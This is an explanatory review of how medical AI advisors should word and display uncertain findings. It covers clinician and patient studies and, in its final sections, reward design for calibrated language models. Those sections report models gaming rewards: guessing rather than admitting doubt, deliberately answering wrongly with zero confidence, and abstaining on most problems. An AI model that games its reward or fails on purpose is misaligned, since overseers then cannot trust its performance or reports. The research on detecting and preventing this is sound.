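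Deferral messages had a better effect in the wildlife study. Bondi and colleagues showed people 80 photos that the AI had deferred, and varied whether they learned of the deferral and whether they saw the AI's prediction. Accuracy improved significantly when people learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photos so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Its predictions were therefore no better than a coin toss, and hiding them was clearly right, but an AI's output on an ambiguous medical case may still contain useful information.

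*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) considers AI that prescribes drugs without a doctor's approval. It proposes that what the AI shows the clinician should depend on why it deferred. If the evidence supports more than one treatment, the AI would show the competing options and its confidence in each. If the AI has seen too few similar patients, it would show the clinical data and make no recommendation, because an unfounded one could lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

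They surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, describing one scenario of each kind:

| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | AI out of its depth |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation, clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The clinicians clearly favoured competing options for ambiguous cases. For unfamiliar ones, showing no recommendation was the most popular choice but fell short of a majority, and some respondents wanted both. Most respondents worked in one university-associated hospital system. The survey also measured only what clinicians want to see, and nobody has yet tested which of the two displays leads to better decisions.

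The proposal also depends on the AI knowing why it is uncertain. If it mistakes an unfamiliar case for an ambiguous one, it will show a list of options that looks well founded but may not include the right one. When the AI can't tell which kind of case it has, withholding the recommendation seems safer, as long as the clinician doesn't take this to mean nothing is wrong.

A reminder may not be enough to prevent that. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions, and those in the deferral group first confirmed that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, but they still missed more treatments. A hospital that lets its AI defer should therefore count misses among deferred patients separately and compare them with the same clinicians' misses when they work without AI.

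## How should an uncertain finding be worded and displayed?

An AI advisor can word the same finding in ways that lead to different decisions. Suppose it finds a lung nodule with a 5% chance of being cancer. It could report this in four ways:

| Wording | What the doctor or patient reads |
|---|---|
| Label | "Suspicious nodule" |
| Bare probability | "5% chance of cancer" |
| Count, with the risks of the next step | "Of 100 people with a nodule like this, about 5 have cancer. If all 100 had a needle biopsy, about 28 would have a collapsed lung, and 11 or 12 would need a drain or a hospital stay." |
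| Recommendation | "Have a biopsy" or "Repeat the scan in three months" |

A label without a number could easily mislead. In the lung scan reports Madanay showed participants, "suspicious" meant a 5% to 15% risk of cancer and "probably benign" meant 1% to 2%. A patient who reads only "suspicious" can't know that 19 in 20 nodules with a 5% risk are not cancerous.

The bare probability corrects that impression but gives no guidance on what to do. The count also shows that if everyone had a biopsy, more people would get a collapsed lung than have cancer, although a collapsed lung usually heals and a missed cancer may become incurable. The biopsy risks in the count come from the VERITAS trial. For a hospital that uses bronchoscopy, the number of collapsed lungs would be about 3.

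The recommendation leaves out the most information. The usual rule for larger nodules is to switch from monitoring to further tests when the probability of cancer reaches about 5%, so either recommendation would be defensible, and the reader would not learn how close the decision was.

Few experiments show how people respond to such differences. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Only two tested how the AI's certainty was displayed, and two tested the style of its advice. The best-known experiments compare labels, probabilities, explanations and recommendations rather than counts, so the main reason to give the count is the information it contains.

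### Recommending an action or flagging a risk

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each person read eight summaries about men having a mental health emergency and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

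One group received no AI advice. The others saw a language model's advice, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Some participants saw advice from a biased model, which the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

The table shows how much the model's advice to involve the police changed the odds that people called them. A value of 1 means no effect.

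| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Other participants | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

When clinicians saw the biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. These differences did not appear when clinicians saw flags instead or had no AI. The instructions had already linked violence to calling the police, so the flag and the recommendation implied the same action. The wording alone seems to have affected how willing people were to follow the model.

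The flag did not help people tell good advice from bad in general. It also weakened the unbiased model's influence on clinicians, from 2.74 to 1.57, which would be a loss if that advice were good. Adam and colleagues did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether flags improve decisions overall. In the nodule example, the experiment suggests that the wording "have a biopsy" would lead to more biopsies than "suspicious nodule", whether or not the AI's estimate was correct.

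### Does it help to show the AI's confidence?

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested two ways of displaying AI advice with 30 US pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photos of filled prescriptions with reference images and accepted or rejected each prescription, checking 100 with AI help and 100 without. Half saw only the AI's result on whether the pill's features matched. The other half also saw a bar chart of the AI's predicted probabilities.

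| Situation (number per pharmacist) | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, no confidence shown | Correct with AI, confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI says accept (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI says reject (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's confidence protects against the most dangerous error, in which the AI approves the wrong drug. The last row is weak evidence for this because each pharmacist saw only two such prescriptions, so the difference is 25 versus 23 correct decisions out of 30.

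Across all four rows, the confidence display reduced the number of wrong drugs that pharmacists accepted from 2.3 to 1.2 per 100 prescriptions, but raised the number of right drugs they rejected from 3.5 to 5.7. Overall accuracy was therefore slightly lower with the display (93.1% against 94.2%). The display was still better if dispensing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as a needless recheck.

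That trade-off would be worse in a real pharmacy, where far fewer prescriptions contain the wrong drug than the 24% in the trial. If the share were 1.5% and pharmacists behaved the same way, the display would cause about 43 extra rechecks for each extra error caught. This may still be worthwhile, since a recheck is quick and a wrong drug can kill. A display that makes doctors more cautious about a nodule could do much more harm, because they may check it with a biopsy.

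A larger experiment tested displayed confidence and explanations separately. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each and asked them to divide 100 percentage points among five possible drugs. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and could revise their answers. Some saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also saw an explanation.

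The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One recommendation, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two choices with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Seeing probabilities made students less willing to follow the AI. This helped them when the AI was wrong and hurt them when it was right, and without explanations the two effects nearly cancelled out (67.7% overall with probabilities, 68.1% without). Some of the benefit may come from seeing the AI's second choice rather than the probabilities. That choice may have been right when the first was wrong, and students who got only one recommendation did not see it.

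Explanations, by contrast, made both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive, probably because a language model can argue fluently for either. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation reduced accuracy by 6.6 points if the AI showed probabilities and by 3.1 points if it didn't. Students who saw wrong advice with an explanation were still more accurate with probabilities than without them (11.6% against 7.3%). It is therefore more accurate to say that explanations removed nearly half of the protection that probabilities had given than to infer, as Khanna and colleagues do, that probabilities make the problem worse.

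Students who had been right at first lost the most. When the AI then gave them wrong advice, they assigned 36% to the correct drug if the AI gave no explanation and 21% if it gave one. These were students choosing among exam answers, and experienced doctors may be harder to persuade.

Other studies of explanations disagree. Jackson and colleagues found 13 on performance, of which five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The form of the explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms in radiology. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

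That result raises doubts about showing competing options in ambiguous cases, which most clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey said they wanted. A list of options can still be useful if it makes a doctor consider a dangerous possibility, but clinicians' preference for a list does not show that it improves their decisions.

### Doctors can also trust an AI too little

An advisor's wording can't help if doctors disregard the finding. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, studied this with 372 Danish family doctors. Each doctor read descriptions of six patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, and estimated each patient's probability of infection before and after seeing a positive or negative test result. Half of the doctors were told that the result came from a familiar urine dipstick test, and the others that it came from an AI tool. Both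 tests had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%.

Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and about 11 points after an AI result. About a third of those with the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. Doctors who ignored the tool were more likely to say they distrusted it or could not see how it worked.

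Even the doctors who used the AI's results misjudged the negative ones. With these accuracy figures, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the chance to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. A doctor who responded to the AI as Huang and colleagues estimate for the whole group would end up at about 65% after a positive result but 35% after a negative one.

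Doctors made this distinction correctly with the dipstick, probably because they had learned in training that a negative result helps rule out infection. With the AI, they were also 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result. Both too little and too much trust in an AI can therefore cause needless treatment.

In a second test, some doctors saw both results and learned that the AI's result already took the dipstick into account. The dipstick added no new information, but they treated it as independent confirmation. Prescriptions nearly doubled when a positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result of the same accuracy. More than three quarters of the doctors still said it was important to see the dipstick separately.

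These results suggest that an advisor should calculate the probability of infection for the doctor. It could report "25% chance of infection, including the dipstick result" instead of "negative" with a sensitivity and a specificity. Huang and colleagues did not test that wording. They chose a yes-or-no result partly because Agarwal and colleagues, in an earlier experiment with radiologists, had found that intermediate AI scores can make decisions worse.

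*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from that experiment, in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Average accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI, or about one fewer error in 190 judgements. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. A displayed probability may therefore be most useful to doctors who know how often they are wrong, but these associations do not show that training doctors to judge this would help.

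The small average gain may also hide larger effects on decisions. Martin counted a condition as diagnosed only if the radiologist gave it a probability above 50%. An AI that raised a radiologist's estimate for a nodule from 1% to 10% could therefore lead to a biopsy without changing the accuracy score.

### Can warnings reduce automation bias?

Some of the Danish doctors ignored the AI, but other experiments have found strong automation bias, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

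| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The display showed the radiologists only a category, with no indication of which suggestions to doubt. The figures show that experience gives only partial protection, but they don't predict how often real software misleads radiologists, because the product was simulated and its error rate was high.

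General training does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course assessed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

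A warning about the specific case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two additions. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9).

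The result is promising, but the trial can't show which of the two additions helped. The errors also suited this method unusually well, because the researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's output and the other three models weren't especially likely to make the same mistakes. Language models often learn from similar data, and if all of them underestimated the same rare disease, the light could be green when the advice was wrong. A hospital would need to test the traffic light on errors that models make on their own before relying on it.

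Warnings also become less useful if they appear too often. If nearly every nodule carries an amber light, a radiologist can't use the light to decide where to look more carefully. If an advisor rarely makes mistakes, its warnings must be very selective, or most of them will appear on correct advice.

### What patients do with the wording

Patients may see a finding without a doctor present to explain it. In Madanay's experiment, participants lost confidence in a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did. But when the AI also rated the risk as low, they agreed with the radiologist's advice about as strongly as when there was no AI (4.55 and 4.57 on the six-point scale).

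Even among participants who read only a radiologist's "probably benign" report, 37% chose immediate imaging over the recommended six-month wait. When the radiologist called the nodule "suspicious" and recommended immediate imaging against the AI's advice, 65% chose immediate imaging. The label, percentage, nodule size and recommendation all changed together, so nobody can tell which of them affected people's choices.

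Patients may reasonably want to know that a second assessment disagreed with the radiologist's, even though a hospital could avoid the loss of confidence by hiding the AI's finding. The radiologist would do better to explain the disagreement, for example by saying that the software included a blood vessel in its measurement of the nodule. Madanay calls for research on how to explain such disagreements.

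A short conversation about AI can make patients less anxious about it. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026) studied 120 people waiting for planned surgery at a Turkish hospital. Nurses spoke to each patient for five to seven minutes. In one group, they explained that AI may support staff but does not replace them, that the care team remains responsible, and that information from AI can be general or uncertain. In the other group, they discussed ordinary preparation for surgery.

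Anxiety scores before surgery averaged 9.3 in the first group and 12.5 in the second. Patients in the first group also reported a greater sense of control. But patients and nurses knew which conversation each patient had been given, and the patients rated their own anxiety soon afterwards. Anxiety fell by at least two points in 80% of the first group and 1.7% of the second. That gap is large enough to suggest that some patients gave the answers they thought the nurses wanted.

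No AI took part in these patients' care, so the trial did not test how to communicate a real finding. Lower anxiety is not always an improvement, because a patient with a 5% risk of cancer might feel calm enough to skip the repeat scan. A trial of wording should also measure whether patients can state their risk and whether they attend the next appointment.

Chatbots have a further problem because the patient both supplies the information and reads the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual source, often an internet search.

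| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and did worse at naming a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. Information was also lost after the models answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of participants then named one. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, a third of them correct. Participants listed 1.3, with 39% correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Asked to justify the choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

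All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer answers. But a better model alone would not solve the second problem, that people see a correct suggestion and don't use it. If a chatbot says a headache could be a migraine, tension or bleeding around the brain, the user is left with the hardest part of the judgement and is poorly equipped to make it. The chatbot could instead begin with the action and the reason for it: "Call an ambulance now, because a sudden headache this severe can be a bleed."

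*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes from Bean and colleagues' study and the test of ChatGPT Health that patients should not currently use public language models for diagnosis or triage. Bean and colleagues' results support caution about diagnosis but give less support to the advice about triage, because people who used other sources chose the right action no more often than those who used the models.

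### Probabilities or categories tied to actions?

The strongest reason to show a probability is that people can apply different thresholds to it. A frail patient may decline a biopsy at 5% while a healthy one accepts it, and a category can't serve both. A probability also distinguishes a 5% nodule from a 14% one, both of which would be "suspicious" in Madanay's reports. And a doctor with information the AI lacks, such as an old scan showing the same nodule, can adjust a probability more easily than a label.

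With categories, every patient with a similar risk gets the same follow-up, and a hospital can check whether it happened. Busy doctors don't have to choose a threshold for each patient. Categories may also prevent errors, given Agarwal and colleagues' finding about intermediate scores and the Danish doctors' difficulty in combining evidence. A category tied to an action can also be based on evidence about that action, whereas nobody has tested a separate plan for every percentage.

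But a category can hide a doubtful choice of threshold. Two nodules with risks of 4.9% and 5.1% are practically identical, yet their labels may suggest that one patient is safe and the other is in danger. A category also discards information that later decisions may need, as when a system passes on "reflux" but leaves out the probability of a heart attack.

An advisor can show both a probability and a recommendation, and which to emphasize depends on the decision. In an emergency, people have little time to consider a percentage, so the recommended action should come first. For a repeat scan, a category with a standard follow-up is probably enough, because the scan does little harm. Before a biopsy or an operation, the probability and the risks of the procedure matter more, and an outright recommendation from the AI could influence the decision too much, as it did in the police experiment.

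For the 5% nodule, the clinician might read: "5% chance of cancer, based on the scan, age and smoking history. This hospital considers a biopsy from 5%." The first sentence lists what the estimate already includes, which might stop the clinician from counting the patient's smoking twice. The second gives the threshold, so the clinician can see that the case is borderline and question the hospital's policy.

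The patient might read: "About 5 in 100 nodules like yours are cancer. You could have another scan in three months to see whether your nodule has grown. A needle biopsy could give an answer sooner, but about 28 in 100 people who have one get a collapsed lung." The patient also needs to know what harm waiting could do if the nodule is cancer, and the doctor may have to explain this because it depends on the patient's health. Hospitals should test such messages with real patients before using them. In Bean and colleagues' study, language models playing patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

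### When the AI finds nothing

A negative finding also needs careful wording, because it rarely means that the condition is absent. For the advisor in the earlier examples, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the risk that remains after a negative finding depends on the risk beforehand:

| Chance of cancer before the finding | Chance of cancer after a negative finding |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
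| 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 9.5% |

"No cancer found" would be a reasonable summary for the person in the first row. For the person in the third row, perhaps someone who has been coughing up blood, the remaining risk is nearly as high as with the 5% nodule. If that person reads the same words, they may wrongly stop looking for the cause of their symptoms.

Correct numbers can give different impressions. For people who start with a 1% risk, "the software misses one cancer in ten" and "about one in 940 people with this result has cancer" describe the same advisor. The first may alarm someone whose risk is tiny. The second is more useful to that person but would falsely reassure anyone with a higher starting risk.

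Doctors can read too little or too much into an AI's failure to flag a problem. The Danish doctors gave negative AI results too little weight, while the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments when the AI withheld its prediction, perhaps because they assumed that nothing was wrong. An advisor should therefore distinguish "looked and found nothing" from "did not look" and "could not tell". PANDA, for example, looks for disease in the pancreas, so a patient whose scan it does not flag should not assume that it also checked the liver or the lungs.

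A low risk score needs a similar caveat. A low score from Clairity Breast could come with this note: "This score estimates your risk over the next five years. It does not show whether you have cancer now, so keep going to your mammograms." This wording addresses Monticciolo's fear that women will skip screening because of a low score, but only a trial could show whether it changes what they do.

A chatbot's negative finding often takes the form of advice to rest at home. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants in every group, including those without a chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, so misplaced reassurance would reinforce that mistake. Advice to stay at home should therefore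 list the symptoms that would change it and how quickly to act if they appear.

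## How can an AI be trained to state its uncertainty and act on it?

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

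Under that reward, "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so the model does best by always answering. It also gains nothing by admitting doubt, because an answer scores the same whether the model states 10% or 99% confidence. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of a model trained this way, which wrote "I'll guess 1" when it couldn't finish a geometry problem.

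On a medical yes-or-no question, the same reward can train a model to hide a danger completely. Suppose the model has to label many lung nodules, each with a 5% chance of being cancer. Answering "not cancer" earns 0.95 per nodule on average and answering "cancer" earns 0.05, so the model learns to flag none of them. The reward treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which implies an action threshold of 50%, far above the 5% risk of each nodule.

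### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule assigns a penalty or reward based on the stated probability and the actual outcome. Under a proper rule, such as the Brier score, a model gets its best average score by stating the true probability. The table shows the average penalty for a model that states the same cancer risk for every patient in a group where 5% have cancer.

| Stated risk | Absolute gap | Squared gap | Logarithmic penalty |
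|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.0500 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.0500 | 0.215 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

Penalizing the model by the absolute gap between its stated risk and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer) would teach it to call everyone healthy, because that penalty is lowest on average at a stated risk of 0%. The squared gap, called the Brier score, is lowest on average at the true risk of 5%. The logarithmic penalty is also lowest there. It depends on how much probability the model gave to what happened, and it becomes infinite if the model rules out something that then occurs.

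With the squared gap, stating a probability of c when the true probability is p adds (c − p)² to the average penalty. If the true probability is 5%, stating 0% adds only 0.0025, while stating 50% adds 0.2025. Such a small penalty for stating 0% is a weakness in medicine, where many decisions depend on small differences between low probabilities.

### A reward for knowing when to answer

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a proper reward from the decision to answer or abstain. The user sets a threshold t, the confidence they require before accepting an answer. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), the weight net benefit gives to a false positive. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 on average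 by answering, while one with a 70% chance would lose 0.2 on average and should abstain.

They first put the threshold in the prompt and varied it at random during training, but the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was. It abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

They then removed the threshold from the prompt. The model gives an answer and its confidence c, and a fixed rule accepts the answer if c is at least the threshold t and abstains otherwise. They average the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. To keep the average finite, they rescale the reward at each threshold so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. This doesn't change the best decision at any threshold.

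For thresholds below c, the system answers and earns 1 or −1. These make up a share c of all thresholds. For thresholds above c it abstains, which contributes c − c² to the average. The total is:

- right answer: c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = 0 − (0 − c)²

Both approaches set the reward as correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared error of the model's stated confidence. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the model honestly states its chance p of being right, its average reward is p², so it also gains by becoming more accurate.

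Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on about 17,000 maths problems and tested on 100 much harder ones. The AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| | Right answers | AUC of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness minus squared error | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
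| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The small model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones without losing accuracy. It did this better than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved far more of the problems.

### Aiming the reward at clinical thresholds

Averaging the reward evenly over all thresholds gives a 90% threshold as much influence as a 3% one. An advisor whose findings lead to scans and biopsies mostly needs its probabilities to be accurate between about 1% and 10%. The following derivation shows how to weight the reward toward that range for a model that states the probability of disease, though this has not been tested as a training method.

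Suppose that at each threshold t, a miss carries a penalty of 1 − t and a false alarm a penalty of t. At 5%, the penalties are 0.95 and 0.05, and this 19-to-1 ratio is the one that makes 5% the right threshold for intervening. If the stated risk c and the true risk p fall on opposite sides of t, the patient gets the wrong decision, which adds an average loss equal to the distance between p and t. Adding up these losses over all thresholds between c and p gives (c − p)² / 2. The squared error is therefore an average over decisions at every threshold from 0 to 100%, and one can average over fewer thresholds instead.

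| True risk | Stated risk | Loss, all thresholds equally | Loss, only 1% to 10% | Loss, 90% of the weight on 1% to 10% and the rest spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 0.0008 | 0.0089 | 0.0081 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.0800 | 0 | 0.0080 |

The first error would deny a patient an intervention at a 5% threshold. The second changes no decision at any threshold up to 10%, yet the ordinary squared error counts it 100 times as heavily. Scoring the model only on thresholds from 1% to 10% makes the first error count more, but the model could then state any risk above 10% without penalty. A surgeon choosing between a biopsy and an operation needs to know how far above 10% the risk is. The mixture in the last column gives the two errors about equal weight.

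Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, prove that honesty remains the only best policy under any such weighting that gives every threshold some weight. The weight at a given probability also determines how strongly the reward corrects errors there. They used weights only to test models, and tried only weights that favour high thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* restricts its average to a clinically plausible range, but it also uses this only to evaluate models. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained with extra weight at both ends of the scale. This reduced wrong answers more when the user demanded high confidence, but the model separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well overall.

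Proofs of this kind assume a model that can learn the exact probability. A real model will make errors, and the weighting affects whether its estimates are too high or too low. With all the weight between 1% and 10%, the penalty for understating an 8% risk by six points is nine times the penalty for overstating it by the same amount. A model that can't estimate the risk precisely would do best to err towards overstating it.

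In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models with a range of proper rewards. Some of these give more weight to errors at low probabilities and, by their formula, the most extreme one gives an error near 1% about 46 times the weight of an equal error near 50%. Models trained with such rewards tended to be more overconfident than models trained with the plain squared error. The tasks were maths and reading questions, but a reward aimed at low clinical thresholds might similarly inflate risk estimates, so developers would need to check for that.

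### Is the answer right, or is the patient ill?

Most of these methods train a model's confidence that its answer is right, but the decision to intervene depends on the probability that the patient has the disease. On a yes-or-no question, either can be calculated from the other, because 95% confidence in "no cancer" means a 5% risk of cancer. Applying the wrong threshold can still hide that risk. A system that reports any answer with at least 90% confidence would report "no cancer" for this patient, although a 5% risk can justify a biopsy.

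Raising the required confidence makes an AI advisor more cautious only for some answers. Requiring 99% confidence before accepting "no cancer" is cautious because anyone with a risk above 1% is sent for another look, but requiring 99% before reporting "cancer" would suppress nearly every useful warning. The weights that favour high thresholds in *BAS* apply equally to both answers.

The conversion fails when there are several possible diagnoses, because confidence in the most likely one, such as reflux in the chest-pain example, doesn't show how dangerous the others are. Asking the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each at least shows the alternatives and their estimated likelihood. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues found that this also reduced severe overconfidence in all five models they tried it on, though they used factual questions rather than diagnoses.

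The same scoring rules can train a model to predict disease probabilities directly, by scoring it on whether the patient had the disease instead of whether its answer was right. But verification bias is a problem, because if the records count undetected cancers as healthy outcomes, even a proper scoring rule will teach the model to understate the risk.

### Deliberately wrong answers

Scoring the disease instead of the answer does avoid one trap. A model rewarded only for accurate confidence can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues showed that models find this loophole. One of their tests used questions about a set of documents from which they had removed two at random, so that some questions became hard to answer. These are the shares that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got right after training:

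| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The third row shows the more worrying failure because it is partial. The model gave up mainly on the harder questions, and a developer who looked only at calibration would see an improvement. Doubling the penalty makes the average reward for an honest attempt negative whenever the chance of success is below 50%, so the model scores higher by failing on purpose. It sometimes did this by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

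Tan and colleagues prove that a proper reward removes this incentive if, at a stated confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Correctness minus the squared error only just meets this condition. The score from *BAS* also meets it, but meeting it did not always protect accuracy in practice. When Tan and colleagues used the *BAS* score as a reward, accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set fell from 53% to 33%.

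A model that states the probability of cancer can't exploit the loophole, because its prediction doesn't affect whether the patient has cancer. The exception is a prediction that affects treatment and so helps to bring about the outcome it predicts.

### Abstaining too often

Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it stop attempting tasks. Arora and colleagues give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback such as abstaining, undoing a change or handing over the task. In principle, the model should attempt a task whenever its chance of success is above c.

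The first test used a maze, where a small neural network could try to reach a goal or go to a nearby safe square. With c at 0.3 or more, ordinary training quickly produced a network that always went to the safe square. Early in training most attempts at the goal fail, so going to the safe square brings more reward. Once the network hardly ever tries for the goal, it has too few successes to learn from. With c at 0.1, the network almost stopped using the safe square.

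Their alternative maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of no error).

The logarithm falls steeply as the probability of success approaches zero, so the objective always gives the model an incentive to try. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on maths with this objective, using instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious instruction cut the share of problems answered wrongly from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

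That is a large reduction, but the model achieved it by abstaining on at least 73% of the problems. The bold version solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 17.8%, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. A hospital could hardly let such a system act alone, even on the cases where it does not abstain.

The objective may explain part of this. Suppose c is 0.8 and the model can solve a problem one time in ten, but can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The simple reward is highest if the model always abstains, whereas the logarithmic objective is highest if it attempts the problem about 22% of the time. Occasional attempts help a model keep learning, but attempting at random is a poor way to choose who gets a biopsy. The method still solved more problems at a given error rate than a model that stated its confidence and abstained below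 a cutoff.

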